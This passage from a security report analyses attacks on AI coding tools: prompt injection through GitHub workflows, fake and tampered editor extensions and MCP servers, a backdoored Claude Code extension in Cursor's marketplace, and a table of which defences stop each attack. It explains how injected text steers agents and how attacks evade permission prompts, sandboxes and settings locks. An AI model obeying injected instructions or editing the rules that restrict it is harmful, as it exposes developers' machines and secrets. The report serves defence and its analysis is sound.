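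Only 103 of the 496 cases gave an attacker direct influence over an agent with tools. In 419, some of which overlap with the 103, the workflow used the model's answer in a later step, such as a command that labels or comments on an issue. The model in these workflows may only return text, but a stranger can influence that text, and the script then acts on it. GitHub's AI Inference, which is a plain model call and not an agent, accounts for 393 of the cases.

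Dividing the exploitable cases by the number of workflows that use each tool shows how much the defaults matter:

| Tool in the workflow | Workflows using it | Exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Claude Code, base version | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| Codex | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Claude Code, standard version | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

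Of the five tools, only the bottom two check who started the job. The shares are probably too low for agents that look up an issue themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend this as the safer design, but Aikido could still exploit it. The scan also did not look for planted instruction files.

Protection is uneven where maintainers have to add it themselves. Ogenrwot and colleagues found 327 agent workflows that use `pull_request_target`, and only 55% of them restrict who can start the agent. Khelifi and colleagues found that 9.4% of the written instructions for GitHub's own agent workflows mention defending against prompt injection. That low share is less alarming than it looks because such a warning only adds text for the model to process, and Wang and colleagues do not count it as a safeguard.

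AI agents therefore account for a small part of the weakness in build pipelines. Of active repositories, 2.3% run a coding agent. If about 4% of those were exploitable, that would be roughly one active repository in a thousand. The estimate is crude because the two studies cover different tools. But the number of possible targets is growing fast. Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude's GitHub tool in September 2026, while Hamsen and colleagues had put the figure at just over 10,000 some months earlier.

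## Fake and tampered add-ons for AI coding tools

The tampered releases of Amazon Q and Cline went out under their makers' names because an outsider had obtained write access or a publishing token. An attacker with neither can publish an imitation for developers to install, as several did in 2025. On 29 October 2026 an intruder replaced Anthropic's genuine Claude Code extension in the marketplace built into Cursor without breaking into Anthropic, which was harder to spot than an imitation.

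### Why AI editors have their own marketplaces

Most add-ons for AI editors are VS Code extensions, because Cursor, Windsurf and several rivals build on VS Code's open-source core. Microsoft's terms reserve its marketplace for its own products, so most of these editors use Open VSX, which the non-profit Eclipse Foundation operates. Cursor runs its own marketplace, which takes extensions from Open VSX and serves users cached copies.

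An extension's identifier is its publisher's name followed by its own name, as in anthropic.claude-code. A company that owns its name in Microsoft's marketplace does not automatically own it on Open VSX. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes how Koi Security, a company that examines software add-ons, found that Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, many of which did not exist on Open VSX. Anyone could have claimed a missing name, and the editors would then have recommended that person's extension. Koi registered some of the names itself with harmless placeholders, and at least 500 developers installed one of them.

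*Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum, reports a related problem with Cursor's feature for importing a developer's VS Code extensions. The user says the import installed a malicious extension from Open VSX, and that the extension had hundreds of installations before it disappeared from the registry. This is one person's report, but the mechanism is plausible because extensions with the same name in two marketplaces can be different software.

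An extension runs with the editor's permissions, so in an AI editor the secrets it can reach include logins for AI services. VPNCentral's *Cursor extension flaw can expose developer API keys and session tokens* notes that an attacker can make expensive requests with a stolen API key and may be able to impersonate the user with a stolen session token. An MCP server often comes from npm, and the developer usually gives it a credential for the service it connects to.

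After a security incident on Open VSX in October 2025, the Eclipse Foundation said it would scan each extension for malicious code and embedded secrets before users could download it. Like Microsoft's scans, this helps against imitations, but a scan at publication cannot detect changes made to a copy afterwards.

### Cheap access to Cursor

In May 2025, Socket reported three npm packages, sw-cur, sw-cur1 and aiide-cur, that were advertised to developers as cheap access to Cursor's AI models. Together they had more than 3,200 downloads. The packages collected the user's Cursor login and sent it to the attacker's server. They then downloaded more code and used it to overwrite one of Cursor's program files on macOS. At least one also turned off Cursor's automatic updates, which would otherwise have restored the original file.

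Removing the package did not clean the machine, because the malicious code was now part of the editor. Users had to reinstall Cursor from an official source and change their passwords. The download count is a poor measure of the number of victims, because a download did nothing until somebody ran the program.

A tool offering unofficial access to Cursor could plausibly need a login and changes to the program, so two steps that should have worried developers looked like part of the service. Cursor's own security made little difference because the attacker never had to get past it.

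### The Solidity extension and the $500,000 theft

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, investigated the theft of about $500,000 in cryptocurrency from a blockchain developer in June 2025. The developer had recently reinstalled the operating system and was careful about what went on the computer. Kaspersky traced the theft to a Cursor extension advertised as a tool for highlighting code in Solidity, a language for writing programs that run on blockchains.

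The extension didn't highlight anything, which the developer took for a bug. When the extension started, it fetched a script that installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-access program. The attackers then used ScreenConnect to add malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

The attackers had copied the description of a genuine extension. A search for "solidity" on Open VSX ranked their copy fourth and the original eighth, although the original had more downloads (about 61,000, compared with about 54,000). Kaspersky pointed out that the ranking also depended on how recently an extension had been updated, and the attackers had updated theirs more recently. Open VSX removed the fake on 2 July. The next day the attackers published another, with an apparent two million downloads and a publisher name that differed from the real one only by a capital I in place of a lower-case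 L.

Snyk's *Cursor IDE Malware Extension Compromise in USD500k Crypto Heist* reports that, according to the VS Code team, Microsoft's marketplace removed the malicious extension within seconds of publication. The extension had stayed on Open VSX for weeks. Snyk advised never relying on unofficial third-party sources, but Cursor users could not easily follow this advice because Cursor's built-in search led to Open VSX. Official sources can also distribute compromised extensions, as Microsoft's marketplace did with the tampered Amazon Q release.

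### The email server that copied the mail

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that the npm package postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email through Postmark, had begun secretly copying every message to an outside address. An independent developer, not Postmark, had published the package. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put the outside address in each email's blind-copy field.

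A permission prompt would not have caught this, because it would have shown only a request to send the message to its intended recipient. The server added the hidden recipient after receiving that request. The model behaved correctly, and the intended recipient got the right email.

Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that some 300 organisations were using the package and that it might be copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Those two estimates are guesses that assume about a fifth of downloads were in active use. The potential harm per email is easier to judge, because companies use services like Postmark to send password resets, invoices and internal notices. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it, but existing installations kept copying mail until somebody removed them.

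Reading the first fifteen versions would not have revealed a problem, so a developer who checked the package carefully in August and let it update in September was as exposed as one who had never checked it.

### From Fireworks to Cursor's marketplace

In each of those cases, the developer had installed software from an unfamiliar publisher. But in the October 2026 attack, some developers who requested Anthropic's Claude Code extension by its correct name in the editor's own marketplace received a version with a backdoor.

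Fireworks AI runs AI models for other businesses. It has more than 10,000 customers, including Cursor and the workplace software company Notion, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks had two breaches that October. In the first, an intruder used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts and reached secrets, datasets and unfinished models in a limited number of them. In the second, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

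Cursor set out what happened next in Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November:

1. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage bucket, an online folder through which it shared data. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied data from the bucket. Cursor does not say which of the two breaches exposed the key.
2. The bucket held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was allowed to use for training models because the users had not switched on Privacy Mode. Cursor had failed to remove the credentials from a small number of these records.
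3. With those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor uses internally. There they found archived source code, customer-support conversations, and passwords or keys that customers had sent to the support team.
4. Among the data exposed from Cursor's internal system was another credential, which let the attacker write to the cache behind the extension marketplace. On 29 October they put altered copies of the Claude Code extension there.

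The key to the bucket was read-only, which would normally limit the damage from a theft, but the files in the bucket contained other keys. Session records are especially likely to contain secrets because a complete record includes the contents of any settings file the assistant opened. Cursor says fewer than 0.01% of customers had exposed API credentials, but the attacker needed only one working credential.

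Cursor does not say whose credentials gave access to its internal services. They most likely belonged to its own employees, who presumably use Cursor to write the company's software.

Cursor's account lists its discovery of the intrusion and the start of its work to revoke credentials before the tampering with the extension. If the events happened in that order, Cursor was already responding to the intrusion when the attacker used a credential that Cursor had not yet revoked. But Cursor gives no date for the discovery, so the list may group related events rather than follow their order. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, three days after the malicious extension was taken down, and says it blocked that attempt.

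### What the altered extension did

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published on the day of the attack, the altered extension was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, just over eleven hours. That covered most of the working day in Europe. Cursor says it removed the extension immediately after detecting it, so detection took most of that time.

The extension still contained Anthropic's code. In The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), Jenn Gile of the research group OpenSourceMalware says the attacker inserted 66 lines in front of it. When the editor started, those lines added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the computer over SSH, under a label that looked like routine usage reporting. They also tried to turn on the computer's SSH service and connect to the attacker's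 server, so that the attacker could get back in through that connection. A background task they set up to reopen the connection about once a minute kept the backdoor in place after the extension was uninstalled.

The code also sent the attacker a description of the machine, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that seemed to hold keys or passwords. The names alone would have shown the attacker which machines had access to cloud accounts and were worth returning to.

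Cursor says the backdoor mostly failed because the attacker's code contained errors and because switching on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Macs and Windows computers. But some developers already keep SSH on for remote access, and the attacker would not have needed to switch it on there. Cursor told affected users to replace every credential accessible from their computers, which is the right advice if some logins might have worked.

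The figure of 5,000 users is an upper limit, covering everyone who requested the affected versions that day and might have received the altered copy. Cursor has not published how many computers ran the code or how many the attacker logged in to. Gile noted that anyone whose extension updated automatically could have received the altered copy without doing anything.

### Versions and platforms

Accounts of the attack differ on which versions and operating systems it affected.

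| Account | Versions | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, 29 October | 2.1.313 | macOS and Windows |
| The Hacker News, 30 October | 2.1.313 | Code for Windows, Linux and macOS |
| Cursor, revised 30 October | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 | macOS and Windows |

Cursor first said it had no evidence that other versions were affected, then listed 2.1.312 as affected the next morning. The Japanese text of Cursor's revised notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, names the Windows and macOS editions but also lists traces that the malware would leave on Linux. Most likely, the attacker wrote one piece of code for all three systems but put it only into the Windows and macOS packages. If so, The Hacker News described what the code could do, and Cursor described which packages contained it.

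The revision also changed the file fingerprints that companies use to search their computers for known malicious files. The fingerprint Cursor first gave for the Windows edition of 2.1.313 belongs to 2.1.312 in the revised list, and the one it first gave for the Mac edition no longer appears. A company that searched only for the original fingerprints could therefore have missed both editions of 2.1.313. Cursor's other check, which looked for the attacker's SSH key, worked for either version.

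### Three companies and one stolen key

A key stolen from Fireworks AI led to a breach of Cursor's marketplace, which then distributed a backdoored version of an Anthropic product. Anthropic had no part in the failures. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) cites a Microsoft statement that Microsoft's marketplace and Claude Code's npm package were unaffected, and that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised. Open VSX never hosted the altered files.

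The attacker changed a stored copy of the official release after it had passed every check on its way into the cache. Because they never published anything, even perfect protection of Anthropic's publishing tokens would not have stopped the attack. The Cline attacker also tampered with a cache but still needed a publishing token to reach users. A signature can reveal such a change if the editor verifies it against a key that the cache's owner does not hold. Cursor's users could install the altered copies, so either the editor made no such check or the attacker had a way to pass it.

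Customers had little chance of seeing the danger, because someone choosing an editor might check Cursor's and Anthropic's security but would be unlikely to ask which company held a key to Cursor's old session records. Cursor has since cut off Fireworks' access and moved its model traffic elsewhere.

The attacker has not been identified. Fireworks linked its first breach to a financially motivated criminal group, and connected its troubles to a wider pattern that Google calls "LLMjacking", in which thieves hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that Google saw some victims incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Planting a backdoor on developers' machines is more elaborate than reselling model access, though the list of variable names would suit a thief looking for more keys to sell.

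### Google's and Amazon's warnings

Google had warned on 8 September 2026, seven weeks before the attack on Cursor's marketplace, that AI coding tools had become a main target for attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it gave two general reasons. The first is that companies now install many more open-source components made for AI, such as MCP servers. The second, which is Google's judgement rather than a measurement, is that assistants have sped up programming so much that developers probably check outside packages less carefully.

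The evidence is firmer for UNC6780, the criminal group that plants files in AI assistants' project folders and sells stolen logins for AI tools. Google says the group tampered with packages on npm, PyPI (the registry for Python) and Docker Hub, a store of ready-made software environments. Its malware steals tokens from the memory of the machines that run GitHub's build jobs, much as the Amazon Q attacker took one from CodeBuild. Tampered packages released with those tokens can pass the automated checks that AI coding tools use to decide whether to trust a package. The malware is now public, and Google expects others to copy it.

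Google also found a server on which an unnamed attacker was managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. This is good evidence that such credentials are traded, but weaker evidence that thieves get them mainly through AI coding tools, because ordinary malicious packages steal the same keys.

On 3 August, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon blamed a North Korean group for the surge in attacks on open-source software. Other security companies call the group Sapphire Sleet, Stardust Chollima or BlueNoroff, and associate it with cryptocurrency theft. Amazon also said that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like, and that attackers are starting to probe AI-based code systems.

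The attribution is plausible. Google links the theft described earlier, in which a developer opened a stranger's archive in an AI editor, to another North Korean group seeking the same kind of money. But the attribution covers open-source packages in general, and a state-backed group cannot account for the whole surge if Google is right that UNC6780 is a criminal group working for profit. Both warnings also came before the attack on Cursor's marketplace, so neither helps identify who carried it out.

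## Which defences stop which attacks

Each of these attacks took several steps, and a defence had to block only one of them. Maintainers can protect the pipeline that builds and releases their software, and developers can limit what an assistant does on their own machines. GitHub, which owns npm, concedes in a review of its recent changes that no single measure can stop supply-chain attacks.

### Approval before a stranger's code runs

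Maintainers can require that one of them review an outsider's pull request before the pipeline builds it. On Amazon Q's repository, CodeBuild started the build automatically. With an approval step, a maintainer would have had to review the outsider's code before it could reach the token.

A maintainer reviewing a pull request still has to notice something wrong. In Wiz's CodeBreach test, the hostile pull request fixed a real bug, and the code that stole the token was in a package it added. *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack* (Houwing, 2025) warns against GitHub's less strict settings, which treat contributors as trusted once they have had a few typo fixes accepted. Under the strictest setting, a maintainer has to review every new push from every outsider, which is a lot of work for a popular project.

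Requiring approval for outside contributors' workflows probably wouldn't have helped an Nx maintainer spot the commands in the pull-request title, though Houwing thought it might have. Nx's title check used the `pull_request_target` event, and workflows triggered by that event start without manual approval (The Hacker News, 2026). Cloud Posse's *Security Update* describes how easily a team that requires approval can assume it covers these workflows too. Nx now requires approval for all outside contributors, but that rule alone doesn't cover the event that let the attacker in.

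### Whether GitHub's changes close the Nx route

The Nx attacker relied on an old branch with a faulty title check, a job token that could write to the repository, and a stored npm token that worked without a second factor. In late 2025, GitHub addressed the problem with old branches and tightened the rules for npm tokens.

Since 8 December 2025, `pull_request_target` has always run the workflow file from a project's default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Nx had removed the flawed title check from its main branch two days before the attack, so this rule would have stopped the attack as it happened. It would not have helped during the roughly 23 hours when the check was on the main branch.

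The npm changes would have made less difference. Since 13 October 2025, granular tokens, which maintainers can limit to particular packages, have lasted at most 90 days, and seven days by default (heise online, *After major attack*). GitHub then revoked all the older "classic" tokens on 9 December (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). But the Nx attacker used the stolen token two days after taking it, so a seven-day token would still have worked. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) also told maintainers that new tokens for build pipelines might need to bypass two-factor authentication, as the Nx token did. In July 2026 GitHub stopped such tokens from creating other tokens or adding maintainers, but its list of restricted actions does not include publishing a new version (GitHub, *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access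 tokens*, 2026).

In June 2026 GitHub went further and changed its standard step for fetching code, which by default no longer fetches a stranger's version in a `pull_request_target` job. That blocks a common mistake, but GitHub (2026) lists several ways round it, and the attack on Nx did not depend on fetching the stranger's code because Nx's workflow pasted the pull request title straight into a script. Projects that pin the step to an exact version, which Houwing recommends as protection against tampering, had to upgrade by hand to get the change.

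The default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories addresses the root cause of the Nx attack. In *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), GitHub moved the start of the block from 2 November to 2 December and scheduled two two-hour trial blocks in between. Maintainers can still allow the event for particular workflows. The Nx team might well have allowed it for their title check, since they didn't see how anyone could steal a secret through it.

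GitHub's late-2025 changes block the route the Nx attacker took, through an old branch, but an attacker who found the same flaw on a main branch could still repeat the rest of the attack. GitHub has also introduced rules that let projects limit who can start a workflow and which events can trigger it, including the manual start that the Nx attacker misused. According to GitHub (2026), anyone with write access can start workflows unless a project sets such a rule.

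An AI assistant may have introduced the Nx flaw. Houwing noticed that the faulty workflow was labelled as generated by Claude Code, and no human reviewer recognised the danger. GitHub's code scanner would have flagged the injection, but maintainers had to turn on workflow scanning themselves.

### Read-only and short-lived tokens

A read-only token would have stopped both of the main 2025 attacks, because the Amazon Q attacker needed write access to commit the prompt and the Nx attacker needed it to start the release workflow. Most test jobs work just as well with a read-only token, so it is one of the easiest controls to adopt, although maintainers of older repositories have to change the default themselves.

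Until 2026, even a job with a read-only token could write to the cache that other jobs used. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* called this "maddening" because maintainers could not prevent it. This write access let Cline's issue-sorting job affect its release job. In June 2026 GitHub made the cache read-only for events that people without write access can trigger, according to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Anyone can open an issue, so the change should cover jobs like Cline's.

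Short token lifetimes help most against attackers who save stolen tokens for later. The Nx attacker used the job's temporary GitHub token within minutes, so its expiry time made no difference. But many of the leaked npm tokens stayed valid for days, and Datadog Security Labs reports that researchers believe the Shai-Hulud worm started in September 2025 with tokens nobody had replaced. npm login sessions now expire after two hours. If the Nx victims' tokens had expired that quickly, few would still have worked when the worm appeared three weeks later.

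### Trusted publishing and its flaws

Trusted publishing removes the stored token, so attackers can't steal it and use it later. npm still has to check which pipeline jobs belong to a project, and in 2026 attackers and researchers found several ways to impersonate a legitimate job.

In October 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) described a flaw that the security company Bloom found. A maintainer sets up trusted publishing by giving npm the names of a GitHub repository and a workflow file. If the maintainer renames, moves or deletes that repository, its old name can become free. An attacker could then create a new repository under that name, add a workflow with the expected file name, and publish the package. GitHub includes a permanent number for the repository in the job's identity token, which would have revealed the switch, but npm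 did not check it until the first successful release (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026). The flaw therefore affected only packages whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing for a repository and never released from it.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month, and carried out the full attack on its own package. The average package had only several hundred downloads a month, but attackers can use a hijacked package to steal tokens for bigger ones. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. An unused configuration now expires after 48 hours, and the first release ties a configuration to the repository's permanent number. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, said it was unknown whether attackers had used the flaw.

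The attack on Red Hat's npm packages didn't rely on this flaw. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that on 1 June 2026 an intruder used a maintainer's compromised account to publish more than 30 packages containing the Miasma worm. The intruder put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches without touching the protected main branch. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains that npm checked the repository and the workflow file's name, which were both correct. The identity token also includes the branch, but npm doesn't check it by default.

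The Nx attacker had also run an altered release workflow from a new branch. If Nx had been using trusted publishing with the default settings in August 2025, the attacker might have published during that run instead of stealing a token. Nx could have prevented this with a GitHub environment, a set of secrets with its own access rules. Houwing recommends keeping a publishing token in an environment that only the main branch can use or that a reviewer must unlock.

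Trusted publishing also fails if hostile code gets into the genuine release job, as it did through the cache in the Cline attack. UNC6426 exploited the same kind of trust between a company's pipeline and AWS.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, rated publishing from a maintainer's own computer with a strong second factor as the most secure method. It recommends this for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers, and accepts that it slows larger teams. But attackers also target maintainers' computers. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog by a Node.js maintainer, describes how strangers pressed the maintainers of many widely used packages to install "review software" from a direct link.

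Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, in which the pipeline uploads a new version and npm holds it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. That would have stopped both the Nx and Cline releases, because each attacker had only a token. It would probably not have stopped the tampered Amazon Q extension, even if the marketplace had offered it, because Amazon's own pipeline built the release and the approver would have seen nothing unusual. Staged publishing is optional, and projects that use it give up fully automatic releases.

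### Signed provenance

The malicious Nx releases lacked provenance, but npm installed them anyway. If npm had refused any version without provenance once a package had started using it, the stolen token would have been useless against the nx package itself.

The later attacks show why attackers might then move into the pipeline. Red Hat's malicious packages and Bloom's test release all had valid provenance. In *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, Mascellino (2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance in September. The provenance record was accurate in each case, but it shows only which repository and workflow produced a package, not whether the code is safe. A tool that checks only for valid provenance would therefore accept these packages.

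### Install scripts and waiting periods

npm 12's default block on install scripts would have stopped the Nx malware and the script that installed OpenClaw through Cline. But as Valsorda's survey points out, blocking scripts helps only if nobody runs the package afterwards with access to anything valuable. People install nx and Cline in order to run them, so an attacker who expected the block could have put the malware in the program itself.

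GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) disclosed that a package fetched directly from a Git repository could run code during installation even with scripts switched off, and npm 12 blocks such packages by default as well. Khan's test against Cline's issue-sorting agent used a package from a GitHub address, so npm 12 would have blocked the request as written. But the agent could run any command, so an attacker could have asked it to run a different one.

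A waiting period works against any malicious release that somebody discovers quickly. The tampered releases of nx, Cline and Amazon Q's extension each lasted less than a day and a half, so a three-day wait would have protected users from all of them. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages, has waited three days by default since July 2026. It doesn't delay security fixes, because a delay would leave known holes open. VS Code's two-hour delay would have been too short to stop any of the three releases.

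Waiting before installing a package helps only if somebody else finds the problem first, as a user did with Nx. If everyone waited, discovery would depend more on automated scanners, which did not detect function-color, the package aimed at Codex users, for about two years. Waiting matters more as agents install more software. Zorz reports that Bloom estimates from its customers' data that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting their dependencies.

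### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Permission prompts would not have prevented the worst 2025 attacks, because the attackers either used flags to bypass the prompts or did not need an agent.

Approval prompts are more useful against planted text, where the attacker has no code on the machine and the model has to propose the command. In CurXecute, Cursor's mistake was to start the new program before the user had answered. A prompt before the program started would have shown the developer an unfamiliar command after a request to summarise some messages, which is a good reason to refuse.

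It is less certain that the developer would have read it. People who see too many prompts develop approval fatigue, the habit of accepting them without looking. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most of what an assistant asks to do is harmless. But someone who has approved the last several dozen requests is unlikely to study the next one.

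A few prompts about unusual actions are likely to protect people better than many prompts about ordinary ones. Starting a new MCP server is rare enough to justify a prompt. Cursor's fix for MCPoison follows this approach, although it also prompts users about some trivial edits.

### Settings the agent cannot edit

An agent should not be able to change the rules that restrict it. The CurXecute and Copilot attacks, Kiro's flaw and the instruction file aimed at Codex all relied on the agent being able to edit a settings file that approved actions or listed programs to start. Blocking such edits is a small inconvenience, because developers rarely change these settings and can do so by hand.

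Blocking an agent from writing to every dangerous file is hard, as the repeated fixes to Cursor and Copilot showed. It would be safer to let the agent write only to ordinary source files and ask before writing to any others than to list forbidden files, though developers would then see more prompts when they asked for help with project configuration.

This control does nothing about settings that a person edits. In MCPoison, a colleague with write access changed the file.

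### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system, not the model, controls which files a program can access and which internet addresses it can reach. A sandbox needs both limits because an agent that can read secrets and reach the internet can send the secrets out, and one that can write anywhere can plant a file that another program runs later.

Sandboxes can also reduce approval fatigue, because an agent doesn't need to ask before taking actions that can't cause harm outside the sandbox. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

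Gemini CLI's folder limit stopped the Nx malware's searches in some runs but not others, which makes it much weaker than a limit enforced by the operating system.

Sandboxes' most common weakness is that they cover too little. The planted AGENTS.md file bypassed Codex's restrictions by adding a tool server that ran outside them. CurXecute would also have escaped a sandbox around the agent's commands, because Cursor itself started the program. The Nx malware and the altered Claude Code extension ran as ordinary software beside the agent, so the agent's sandbox would not have contained them.

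Running the whole project in a container or on a separate machine limits the secrets that malware can steal. If a developer had installed nx in a container with only the project's files, the nx malware would have found only the secrets inside it. This takes considerable work, since the developer has to set up the container, connect the editor to it and decide which credentials to put in. An assistant that tests code against a real cloud service also needs a real key, which malware could steal. A key for a test account with few permissions would limit the loss.

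### Keeping secrets off the disk

The Nx malware would have found fewer secrets if developers had stored them in a password manager that released them only when needed.

The most damaging secret was the GitHub token, which the malware got by running GitHub's command-line tool. Moving the token from a file to the system's password store would not have helped if the tool still gave it to any program that requested it. The developer would need a store that requires a fingerprint or password each time, which gets tiresome because tools use the token all day. Companies also have to check that staff use such a store, which Nx had not done before the Nx Console attack of May 2026.

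Secrets also collect in places that developers don't think of as storage, such as Cursor's session records.

### Training models to resist injection

Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text, and newer models do much better than those of 2025. But Anthropic estimates that a patient attacker still has about a one-in-five chance of getting past Opus 4.6, and the same attacker can try again on another project, so training cannot be the only defence.

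Resistance to prompt injection helps only against attacks that rely on a model mistaking someone else's text for an instruction. It doesn't help against the Nx malware, which submitted its prompt as the user, or against most configuration-file attacks, which don't depend on the model's judgement.

Resisting an attack can also make a model less useful. In the replay of real injections from GitHub, Claude Sonnet sometimes returned nothing, which is safe but wouldn't help a maintainer who wanted the issue sorted.

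### Incidents and controls compared

In the table, "yes" means the control would have stopped the attack as it happened, although the attacker might have found another way. "Trusted publishing" means using it with npm's default settings and no stored token left over.

| Control | Amazon Q | Nx | CurXecute | MCPoison | Cline | Cursor marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an outsider can start a job | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | Yes | No |
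| Read-only job token | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Trusted publishing | No | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Second-factor approval of each release | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Installer requires a valid signed origin | No | Yes | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Install scripts off | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Three-day wait before updating | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
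| Prompt before starting a new or changed program | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Settings the agent cannot edit | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sandbox around the agent's commands | No | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | No |
| Secrets kept out of files | No | Disputed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model trained to resist injection | No | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | No |

The disputed cells depend on the following points:

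- Approval would have delayed the Amazon Q build, but nobody has published the pull request, so it is unclear whether a reviewer would have seen the danger.
- GitHub's approval setting does not apply to the event that Nx used, although a rule that did cover it would probably have exposed the commands in the title.
- With trusted publishing, the Nx attacker could not have saved a token for later but might have published directly from the altered workflow.
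- The token used for Cline's February release would not have existed under trusted publishing, but the attacker's code could have run inside the genuine nightly job.
- Requiring provenance would have stopped the Cline release only if earlier versions already had it, since otherwise npm would have had nothing to miss.
- A signature check would have caught the altered Claude Code extension if Cursor's editor had checked it against a key outside the attacker's reach, and Cursor has not explained whether it did.
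- The Cursor attacker changed copies of existing versions, so a wait counted from the original release date might already have run out.
- A sandbox would have stopped CurXecute if it had blocked changes to the MCP file, but not if it had covered only the agent's commands.
- Cline's agent could not have downloaded the attacker's package from a sandbox without internet access, but its maintainers had deliberately given it the web.
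- Better storage would have kept some secrets from the Nx malware, but probably not the GitHub token, because GitHub's tool handed that over on request.
- A newer model might have ignored the text in the CurXecute and Cline attacks, but the attackers could have kept rewording it until one version worked.
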